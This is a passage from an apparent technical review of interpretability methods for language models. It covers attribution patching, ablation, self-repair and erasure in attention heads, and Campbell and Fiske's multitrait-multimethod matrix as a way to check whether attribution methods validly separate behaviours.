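Edin and colleagues' correction, called GIM, changes the backward pass but not the model's output. It recalculates the attention weights after dividing the scores by 2, which spreads attention more evenly. In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the third weight from 0.9 to 6.3 per cent and the product in the gradient formula from 0.0045 to 0.030, so the gradient is no longer close to zero. In their tests, this modified gradient tracked the effect of removing both scores better than the ordinary gradient did.

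GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Without halving, the gradient counts the input's effect twice, once through each quantity. For example, if a query is 4 times the input and a key is 5 times the input, an input of 3 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero would remove 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360.

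The MIB benchmark's circuit performance ratio is higher when small circuits recover more of the model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts the answer, GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07. Edin and colleagues argue that the second measure is flawed because it penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects.

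The benchmark results are weak evidence about attention in particular. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a related task, scoring input tokens, and removed one of its changes at a time. The attention change usually mattered least. For yes-or-no questions in Llama-3.2 3B, the main score was 0.72 with or without the attention change, but it fell to 0.49 without the fixed normalisation and to 0.47 without the halving.

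### The Hydra effect

In the attention example, the methods that test single scores all give zero, but redundancy between layers tends to make methods disagree. McGrath and colleagues found little relation between direct and total effects before the late layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They also found that the direct effect was usually larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be larger, because removing a layer should also damage whatever later layers build from its output.

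To find out why, McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

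In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would then lower that logit by only about 0.6. The relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for it was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

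Because the compensation was roughly linear, attribution patching would probably include it and agree with ablation on a value near 0.6. Direct logit attribution would give 2. All three numbers would be accurate, but a researcher who counted methods would find two results that suggest the component is minor and one that suggests it is major.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes this behaviour in GPT-2 small. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would favour models with backup components. But Chinchilla 7B shows the behaviour and was trained without dropout, so the behaviour doesn't require dropout.

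### Self-repair and erasure leave the same gap

The name "Hydra effect" suggests that new components step in, but at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that stopped suppressing the answer. McGrath and colleagues separate the two mechanisms with a pair of toy equations. Let u be a number set by the prompt and let x be a component's output, which normally equals u. The final output is y = x + f, where f is a later component's response:

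- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In the first case the later component cancels x. In the second it does nothing until x goes missing, then supplies the same value. With u = 2 and a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Measurement | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution of the first component | 2 | 2 |
| Removing the first component | 0 | 0 |
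| Direct logit attribution of the later component | −2 | 0 |
| Removing the later component | −2 | 0 |
| Removing both | 0 | 2 |
| Interaction | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who looks only at the first component sees a gap of 2 in both cases, although the component supplies the whole output in one and contributes nothing in the other. The interaction is also the same in both, so the researcher has to examine the later component too. If it opposes the answer before anything is removed, it is an eraser. If removing either component alone does nothing but removing both destroys the output, the two are redundant.

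### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later layers, using 300 samples of training text. The output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stayed almost intact until layer 2, where six of the eight attention heads together wrote a near-opposite vector. Those heads removed a median of 90.7 per cent of L0H2's output.

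To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers hid its output from each head's value input. With this change, 91 per cent of L0H2's output remained in the stream after layer 2, compared with 12 per cent normally.

Direct logit attribution gives large scores of opposite sign to L0H2 and the heads that erase its output. Across 30 text samples, their contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

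The researchers then built four prompts on which L0H2 scored highly. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". L0H2 appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its score hardly changed. The scores of other heads that ranked highly on the same prompts changed a great deal.

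This second test shows that L0H2 doesn't use the prompt to choose "bottom", but it doesn't show erasure. A head that always adds the same vector, like the one that always favours "is", would give the same result even if nothing erased its output. The evidence for erasure comes from tracking the vector through the stream. The four prompts also can't show how often direct logit attribution misleads, because the researchers first looked for tokens that L0H2's usual output favours. Janiak and colleagues advise testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which would give L0H2 a score near zero on these four prompts.

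### Opposition that is already there

The toy equation for self-repair describes a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this rarely happens and that most apparent repair is the release of an opposition already active in the intact model. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's total effect on the verdict.

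Removing such a neuron gives only one measurement, which can't separate a switch from a gradual response. So they varied its signal in steps and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

- E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron carries no information about the verdict, and −1 when it carries the signal from a matched statement with the opposite answer. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when λ is 0. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the neuron's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

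Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal, one neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from 2.1 against the verdict to 3.9 in favour of it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the indirect object task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

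The gradual response is well supported for this task, but it doesn't show that every counterweight opposes the answer in the intact model. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 when λ is 1 and 1 when λ is 0, so it fits the law perfectly but is a dormant backup. The law also doesn't cover attention moving between identical values, which needs no opposing component. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 units with positive slopes may not hold for other units.

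Their method explains why studies report such different amounts of repair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Zero ablation on the true statement then corresponds to λ = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement it corresponds to λ = +4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it. Any compensation depends on λ, which the researcher didn't choose and which changes from prompt to prompt.

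Rescaling the stream can also make up for a removed component, but it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The figure is low partly because they reversed signals instead of deleting components, and reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the stream as deletion does.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair comes from the indirect object task, where Wang and colleagues identified eight backups for the three name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate for the name movers. Removing all three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

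The researchers also tested whether the backups' response causes the recovery. They removed the name movers but fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, so the backups couldn't react. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could react. Unlike a rise in direct logit attribution, this shows that the backups' change affects the answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. In that case, a researcher cannot distinguish the two using scores built only from these measurements, however many scores they combine. The scores are guaranteed to agree that both components are unimportant.

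But the eight heads don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' activations with those from prompts containing three different names, and measured total effects. After they removed the name movers, the effect of one backup, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another, L11H2, switched from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. However, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. So the label "backup" isn't enough to predict the result of removing a head together with the name movers.

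Removing more components can do less damage. In the same study, removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but once it is removed they lower the difference by 1.07, pushing the model towards the wrong name. Neither measurement alone gives the importance of those heads.

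### Removing a component or restoring it

Patching in both directions can reveal some redundancy without removing components together. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe connections as logic gates. One input is enough at an OR gate, all inputs are necessary at an AND gate, and the inputs contribute separate amounts at an ADDER gate.

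Suppose an OR gate outputs the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂, and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Removing one input on the clean prompt changes nothing, while restoring one on the altered prompt brings the output back to 1. Attribution patching misses the gate if it uses the gradient on the clean prompt, which is 0, but finds it if it uses the gradient on the altered prompt, which is 1.

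Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort connections. Those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, those that matter only when removed belong to AND gates, and those that matter both ways belong to ADDER gates. The cut-offs for removing and restoring must be comparable, because if one is stricter, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections.

Restoring a head and removing it can give very different estimates of its importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored the clean activation of the name mover L9H9 in the altered run, the logit difference rose by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. When they removed the head from the clean run, the logit difference fell by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Restoring also misses some heads. It had almost no effect for those that detect a repeated name, because the rest of the altered run contained no repeated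 name for them to use.

Different answers from patching and ablation don't always mean that something has been repaired, however. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which components add up and the sign of a final score decides the answer. Let component i contribute βᵢαᵢ to the score, where βᵢ is fixed and αᵢ depends on the prompt. For two prompts with opposite answers, the receiver and the donor:

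- Patching the donor's activation into the receiver changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))
- Ablating the component changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(receiver)

The first number depends on the contrast between the prompts, and the second depends on the component's level on one of them, so neither limits the other. The two interventions disagree about whether a component can flip the answer when only one of the changes is large enough to move the score across zero.

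Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, so the receiver's score is −1 and the donor's is 2. Patching either component raises the receiver's score to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't change the answer. Patching a component therefore suggests that it controls the answer, while ablating it suggests that the model can do without it.

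Khemais calls this redundancy, but no component here responds when another is removed, and their effects add. The disagreement comes from using two baselines, the donor's activation and zero, not from self-repair.

The simplified model also only approximates real transformers, because it omits the interaction that occurs when removing a head changes the input to the next MLP layer. Khemais measured the size of this interaction in 39 ablations of small trained transformers. The larger it was, the worse the simplified model predicted the result, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A clean cut-off between good and bad predictions appeared in the first 14 ablations but not in the other 25.

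### Is a score of zero wrong?

A result of zero from single ablation can be correct. In the attention example, removing one score leaves the output unchanged, and someone who plans to remove only that score needs to know this. On this view, joint ablation measures a different effect, that of removing several components together, rather than correcting the first result.

Edin and colleagues largely accept the point. They reply that the right test depends on what the intervention would change. If it would change several interacting attention scores at once, their joint effect is relevant. Otherwise, the effect of the single score is. An earlier component often affects many scores in later layers, and tracing which ones would change becomes impractical in a deep model. GIM is based on the assumption that all the interacting scores change, which they call naive and expect to be wrong for some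 inputs and models.

Their reply is convincing for claims about where information comes from, but it doesn't make joint effects a better measure in general. Single ablation directly tests whether the model needs a particular head on these prompts. But single scores near zero don't support the claim that several heads play no part in the behaviour, because that claim is about the whole group.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows how wrong the second inference can be. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and picked out components that had large gradients but little effect when removed. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint fall is 14 times the average fall for a single component, though Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results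 predict. Even for a group of two, the separate falls would add up to 6.2 points, and the joint fall would be about seven times that. Joint falls ranged from 10 to 73 points.

The gradient overstated the importance of redundant components in these networks but understated it in the attention example. Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to the model's weights, which can be large even when small changes in activations cancel. Findings about this kind of gradient score therefore may not hold for attribution patching.

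Positive scores are safer to interpret than scores near zero. If removing a component lowers the logit difference, the model depends on it at least somewhat despite any repair, though the drop may understate the component's effect in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the layer that normally acts or to the layers that would replace it. A paper can avoid this dispute by reporting the direct effect, the single-ablation effect and the joint effect separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly recommend reporting interactions as findings, as epidemiologists do, instead of trying to eliminate them.

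### Choosing which components to remove together

Testing every combination is possible only for very small groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three, and each needs its own run on every prompt. It is usually better to start by removing all the components named in a claim, then look for others whose effects have grown.

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, does this. For each remaining component, it measures the effect of removal in the intact model and again after removing the named set, then ranks the components by the increase:

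- Growth = size of effect with the named set removed − size of effect with it present

Subtracting the original effect excludes components that are equally important in both states, since these are not backups. For the three name movers, the method needs 284 runs per prompt, with two for each of the other 141 heads and two reference runs.

The researchers scored the rankings by the chance that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model, a version of AtP\*, scored 0.665. Taking the difference between two AtP\* scores, one from the intact model and one from the model without the named set, gave 0.938. Researchers may therefore still be able to use this approach on a large model, by screening with gradients that they recalculate after removing the named set.

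A high score still leaves false alarms near the top of the list, since only 8 of the 141 heads were documented backups. The method also worked less well outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, adding the heads it chose to a circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next most active heads of the same type in only five.

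Other signs can add candidates to the list:

- A component scores highly on direct logit attribution but not on ablation. The later components whose own direct effects change after its removal are the ones to test with it.
- A component matters when restored but not when removed, so another may be able to replace it.
- Several tokens share a head's attention and carry similar values. The scores for all of them should go together.
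- A later unit reads from the direction that the first component writes to. Ahmad and colleagues found that this alignment, calculated from the weights alone, predicted the strength of the coupling with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. It does not predict whether the later unit supports or opposes the first.

Once there is a candidate, measuring the output under four conditions distinguishes most of the explanations: nothing removed, only the named set removed, only the candidate removed, and both removed. The table applies when the named set directly supports the answer.

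| Pattern | Likely explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Both single effects near zero, large joint effect | Either can do the job alone | Restore each one separately in the altered run |
| The candidate's effect grows from near zero after the named set goes | Backup | Hold the candidate at its intact output and see whether the recovery disappears |
| The candidate opposes the answer at first, and less so afterwards | Erasure or another counterweight | Vary the named set's signal in steps |
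| The joint effect is smaller than the sum of two positive effects | One component depends on the other's output | Block the connection between them |
| The joint effect equals the sum | No interaction for this pair | Test a larger group if other signs of repair remain |

Removing several components at once can damage a model for reasons unrelated to redundancy, so the result should be compared with the effect of removing other groups of the same size. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in effect on the model's predictions. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, and the ranking score fell to 0.40. They also held the normalisation factor fixed, and the score rose to 0.983, so rescaling couldn't explain the original result. It also helps to measure the effect on unrelated text,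 because a group whose removal disrupts everything the model does is unlikely to be a backup for one task.

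## Checking that the methods separate different behaviours

A component can pass every test so far without being specific to the behaviour under study, because the model may rely on it for almost everything. In that case, even an accurate score on the indirect object task would be little evidence of how the model picks the right name. To check for this, a researcher has to score the same components on a different task and compare the results.

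### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score mixes the trait being measured with effects of the measurement method. For example, they cited a 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The two qualities are very unlikely to be that closely related, so the raters' general impression of each teacher probably influenced both ratings.

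Agreement between methods therefore supports validity only to the extent that the methods differ. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows reliability, meaning that the measurement is repeatable. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as the two ends of a continuum. In one of their data sets, staff, teammates and the trainees themselves rated 124 trainee clinical psychologists. On assertiveness, the staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, but the teammate and self ratings correlated at only 0.46. The staff had seen the other ratings before giving their own, but that may not explain the whole difference, because staff and teammates also both judged the trainees from outside.

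A measure of one trait must also not track other traits. A social intelligence test from the 1930s did not meet this requirement. Three of its parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a general mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no evidence that the test measured a separate ability.

To check for both problems, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They look for four things:

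- Different methods agree about the same trait.
- This agreement is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first condition is convergent validity, and the other three are evidence of discriminant validity. Few of the data sets they examined met all four. In a study of rats, for example, an activity wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst. Its measurements of the two drives correlated at 0.87, while repeated measurements of the same drive correlated at 0.83 and 0.92.

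### A matrix for 144 heads

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can take the place of the people, and the traits can be a head's importance for each of two tasks. One task is indirect object identification ("names"). The other is the greater-than task ("years"), which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". Its output measure is the logit of a later year minus the logit of an earlier one.

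The correlations below are made up for illustration. They compare the absolute values of the scores across heads. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which a researcher can measure by scoring the heads on two halves of the prompts.

| | Direct, names | Direct, years | Ablation, names | Ablation, years | Attribution patching, names | Attribution patching, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
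| Direct, names | (0.96) | | | | | |
| Direct, years | 0.60 | (0.96) | | | | |
| Ablation, names | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.96) | | | |
| Ablation, years | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.96) | | |
| Attribution patching, names | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | (0.96) | |
| Attribution patching, years | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | (0.96) |

Direct logit attribution on names correlates at 0.50 with ablation on years, though both the method and the task differ. Most of the agreement between these two methods on names would therefore remain if they were scoring different tasks. In a paper covering only names, the correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90 would look like solid agreement.

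Direct logit attribution passes the second test by only 0.10. It fails the third because its scores for names correlate as strongly with its own scores for years as with ablation scores for names. Ablation and attribution patching pass both tests easily. But attribution patching is an estimate of ablation, so the 0.90 correlation between them is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. The fourth test needs at least three tasks, because two tasks have only one relationship between them.

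If the two tasks really use different heads, the matrix can separate three explanations for the scores:

| What the scores mainly reflect | Same task, different methods | Different tasks, same method | Different tasks, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for each task | High | Low | Low |
| General size of each head's output | High | High | High |
| Something peculiar to each method | Low | High | Low |

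Taking absolute values makes the second pattern more likely. Suppose a head's score on each task is the size of its output times an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the output sizes have a standard deviation equal to their mean across heads. The signed scores on the two tasks are then uncorrelated, but their absolute values correlate at about 0.47. Researchers who rank components by absolute value should therefore calculate the matrix both with and without signs.

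Researchers can also measure output size directly and control for it. If every score in the illustrative matrix correlates at 0.7 with output size, this adjustment lowers the correlation between direct logit attribution and ablation from 0.60 to 0.22 when both are measured on names, and from 0.50 to 0.02 when attribution is measured on names and ablation on years.

The adjustment can remove too much, though, since a head may write a large output because its contribution matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* addresses a similar problem in benchmark scores, where standard factor models extract a dominant "capability" that mostly reflects each model's parameter count. The paper treats model size as an influence on capabilities but keeps the two separate.

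A high correlation between tasks can also be genuine, because the tasks may share heads. Campbell and Fiske faced this ambiguity with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Scores on verbal questions about one subject correlated at 0.45 and 0.49 with scores on pictorial questions about the other. Experience in workshops could explain this, but so could the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared. They thought interpreting the result required more varied traits and methods, and recommended including traits that ought to be unrelated.

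### When the method matters more than the task

Published results from larger models show a similar failure. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two methods related to attribution patching. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, while RelP uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead. Both multiply the result by the same difference in activations.

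Even so, the two methods' scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 0.23 of all the components in either circuit, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, the two methods have about 37 per cent of their components in common on one task, and EAP-IG reuses about 72 per cent of its components on another. Campbell and Fiske's third test requires the reverse, with more agreement between methods on the same task than between tasks under the same method.

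The usual ablation test wouldn't have revealed the problem. On most tasks, removing a circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 5.4 points for RelP.

Part of the overlap comes from the choice of unit. In the two Gemma-2 models, 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers. If a circuit contains 23 components, a tenth of the total, and all of them are MLP layers, it leaves out only three of the 26. Any two such circuits must share at least 20 components, an overlap of 0.77, whatever the tasks are. A matrix restricted to attention heads avoids this problem.

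Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but less consistent across examples of the same task. Only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples.

Low overlap between methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions on the same type of input also produced different circuits, and they suggest that search methods sample from a set of equally valid circuits. Repeating each method on new prompts would show how much of the gap between 0.23 and 1 comes from this variation.

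### Choosing a closer comparison

Two methods can pass the multitrait-multimethod matrix even when their agreement is mathematically guaranteed. Integrated gradients along one head's path gives the same result as ablation on both tasks, so the correlation between the methods within each task is 1. If the tasks use different heads, the correlations between tasks are low, and the methods appear to have excellent convergent and discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske avoid this by requiring methods that researchers have no prior reason to think are related, which here means first checking whether the algebra forces the methods to agree.

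The result also depends on which behaviours the matrix contrasts. The head that favours the first name in a sentence would score highly on names under all three methods and near zero on years, so it would pass even though it doesn't identify the indirect object. In Campbell and Fiske's parallel example, a researcher could easily distinguish social poise from an interest in art, but would also need to distinguish it from leadership. For the indirect object claim, copying the first name or raising the logits of all names would be a harder comparison than completing a year. Nobody can test every alternative, so a successful matrix shows only that the scores distinguish the behaviours it includes.

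The methods can differ in something other than their formulas. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the matrix to evaluations of language models and treats changes to a prompt, such as paraphrasing or translation, as the methods. If a model's answers change under translation but not under paraphrasing, the paper attributes the instability to the translation rather than to the model in general. Ablation scores from several wordings of the indirect object task could fill a matrix in the same way.

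### Agreement in a network that has learned nothing

A second control is to run the methods where there is no behaviour to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some explanation methods still produced much the same heatmaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a method can produce convincing structure that is only weakly connected to the model's computation.

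*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same control to features, which are patterns in a language model's activations that correspond to a concept. It repeats its search on random-weight copies of three models. In the copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of the 175 features reached the cut-off for detection, while 11 did in the copy of Mistral 7B. The average detection score, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.60 to 0.68 in the random copies and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models. The study attributes the above-chance scores in the random copies to similarities between the input embeddings that survive random layers. Comparing the trained models with chance alone would have attributed some of the effect of those similarities to training.

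*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the control into a statistical test that also applies to circuits. A researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, runs the same analysis on many randomised networks, and calculates:

- p = (1 + number of randomised networks that do at least as well) / (number of randomised networks + 1)

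One measure of agreement is the correlation between two methods' scores across heads. If the correlation is 0.60 in the trained model and at least 0.60 in 12 of 99 randomised ones, p is (12 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.13. With only one randomised network, p cannot be below 0.5, however large the difference is. Integrated gradients along one head's path matches ablation in every network, so p for that pair is 1, apart from numerical error.

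Direct logit attribution and zero ablation could also agree closely in an untrained model. If the initial weights are small enough that later layers barely respond to a head's output, the head's total effect stays near its direct effect. High agreement in untrained models would show that the methods can agree without any learned mechanism. Low agreement would be less informative, because this control can miss correlations that come from output size. Heads with random initial weights tend to have outputs of similar size, but the sizes can vary widely after training.

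Testing the trained model on a task it can't do avoids that weakness. For example, GPT-2 small can't tell whether a six-digit number is divisible by seven. Six in seven numbers aren't, so "no" is usually correct on a random sample. Suppose a head always adds 1 to the logit of "no" relative to "yes", and no later component responds. Its average contribution to the correct answer is 6/7 − 1/7, or about 0.71. With a zero baseline, all three methods will give this score, and the head will appear to detect divisibility. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the average falls to zero, although the methods still agree perfectly on each prompt. A researcher should therefore compare methods on single prompts as well as on averages.

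*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) studies the effect of patching in activations from runs in which a model writes out its reasoning. As a control, it patches in random vectors, ranks the heads by how well this works, and then patches the top-ranked heads together. The control needs to repeat the ranking step because the best of many random patches can look effective by luck. It would be weaker if the random vectors were much larger or smaller than real activations, because the difference in size could explain the result.

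### The dispute over agreement as a test

Researchers who study which input words matter to a model have already argued over whether agreement between methods is a good test. In 2019, Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They found that attention ranked words quite differently from gradient methods and from methods that remove one word at a time. Other researchers then cited higher correlations with such methods as evidence that their versions of attention were better. Mohankumar and colleagues, for instance, modified a network so that its attention weights correlated better with integrated gradients.

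*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the methods used as the standard agree with each other. The paper compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and three other methods on five datasets. The average Kendall correlation, which compares how two methods order every pair of words, was 0.27. It was 0.43 for an older recurrent network but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 56 per cent of the time.

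These averages exclude pairs of methods with closely related algorithms, which can correlate more strongly than other pairs. On DistilBERT, for example, integrated gradients correlated at 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, but at only 0.05 to 0.22 with DeepLIFT. The correlation also depends on the model. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.87 in the recurrent network but at 0.05 in DistilBERT.

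Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading methods by agreement. A rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are, so it can't show that either is right. Methods can also disagree without being wrong, because several different rankings could describe the same prediction equally well. Grading by agreement ignores this possibility and would imply that at most one of their methods could be close to ideal on DistilBERT.

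They make an exception for cases where the correct ranking is known. This exception covers using activation patching to check attribution patching, but not using either method to confirm that a head identifies the indirect object.

Later studies found widespread disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) turned practitioners' views of what counts as disagreement into measures, such as how often two methods rank a pair of features in the same order. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that study covered six methods and four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues that low correlation with other methods can't discredit attention when those methods don't correlate with each other.

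Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to differences in the baseline, the integration path or the definition of a missing feature. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also examines the choice of baseline, and uses simulated data to test whether each method attributes predictions correctly.

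*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could be useful to someone who needs consistent explanations, but it makes agreement a poor test of whether the explanations are correct. For example, training could raise agreement by making the model closer to linear, since many attribution methods give the same results on linear models.

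### Borsboom's objection

The matrix improves on a single correlation but still consists of correlations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that correlations are the wrong basis for validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in test scores. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores.

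This is hard in psychology, where nobody can trace every step from a person's assertiveness to a teammate's rating. In a language model, researchers know every calculation between a head's activation and its importance score, so they can meet the demand more directly. For example, direct logit attribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers, so on Borsboom's account it can't be a valid measure of the total effect, even if its scores correlate strongly with the total effect across heads.

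The reply works for a claim about how much an activation changes the logit difference under a given baseline. A claim that a head identifies the indirect object also depends on how a name's role in the sentence affects the head's activation, which the formulas for the scores don't show. For the head that favours the first name, researchers could correctly trace every step from activation to score and still misunderstand what determines the activation. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what the component does.

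Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers whether interpretability could meet Borsboom's demand when the capability is broad, such as reasoning. He finds the evidence too fragmentary, because most known mechanisms concern narrow behaviours. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 approach, which defines an attribute by a network of predicted relations to other attributes and to observations.

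His objection has less force for a claim about one attention head, because the claimed behaviour is narrow and researchers can change both the prompt and the activation. If a head identifies the indirect object, its score should stay positive when the names swap places, its output should change when a different name repeats, and removing it should have little effect on how the model completes a year. These predictions combine the two approaches, since each concerns a cause that researchers can manipulate and together they form a small network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

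## Estimating how far an agreement should raise confidence

Even when the formulas allow two methods to disagree, their agreement can provide anywhere from almost no evidence to as much as two independent findings would. We can calculate the amount with Bayes' theorem, and it depends mainly on how often the methods are wrong together.

### From one positive result to three

Suppose that, before any tests, a component has a 0.2 probability of mattering to a behaviour. This is close to the share of GPT-2 small's heads in the published indirect object circuit (26 of 144). Suppose also that each method gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the components that matter and 20 per cent of those that don't. These two rates are illustrative.

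The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here the odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.50.

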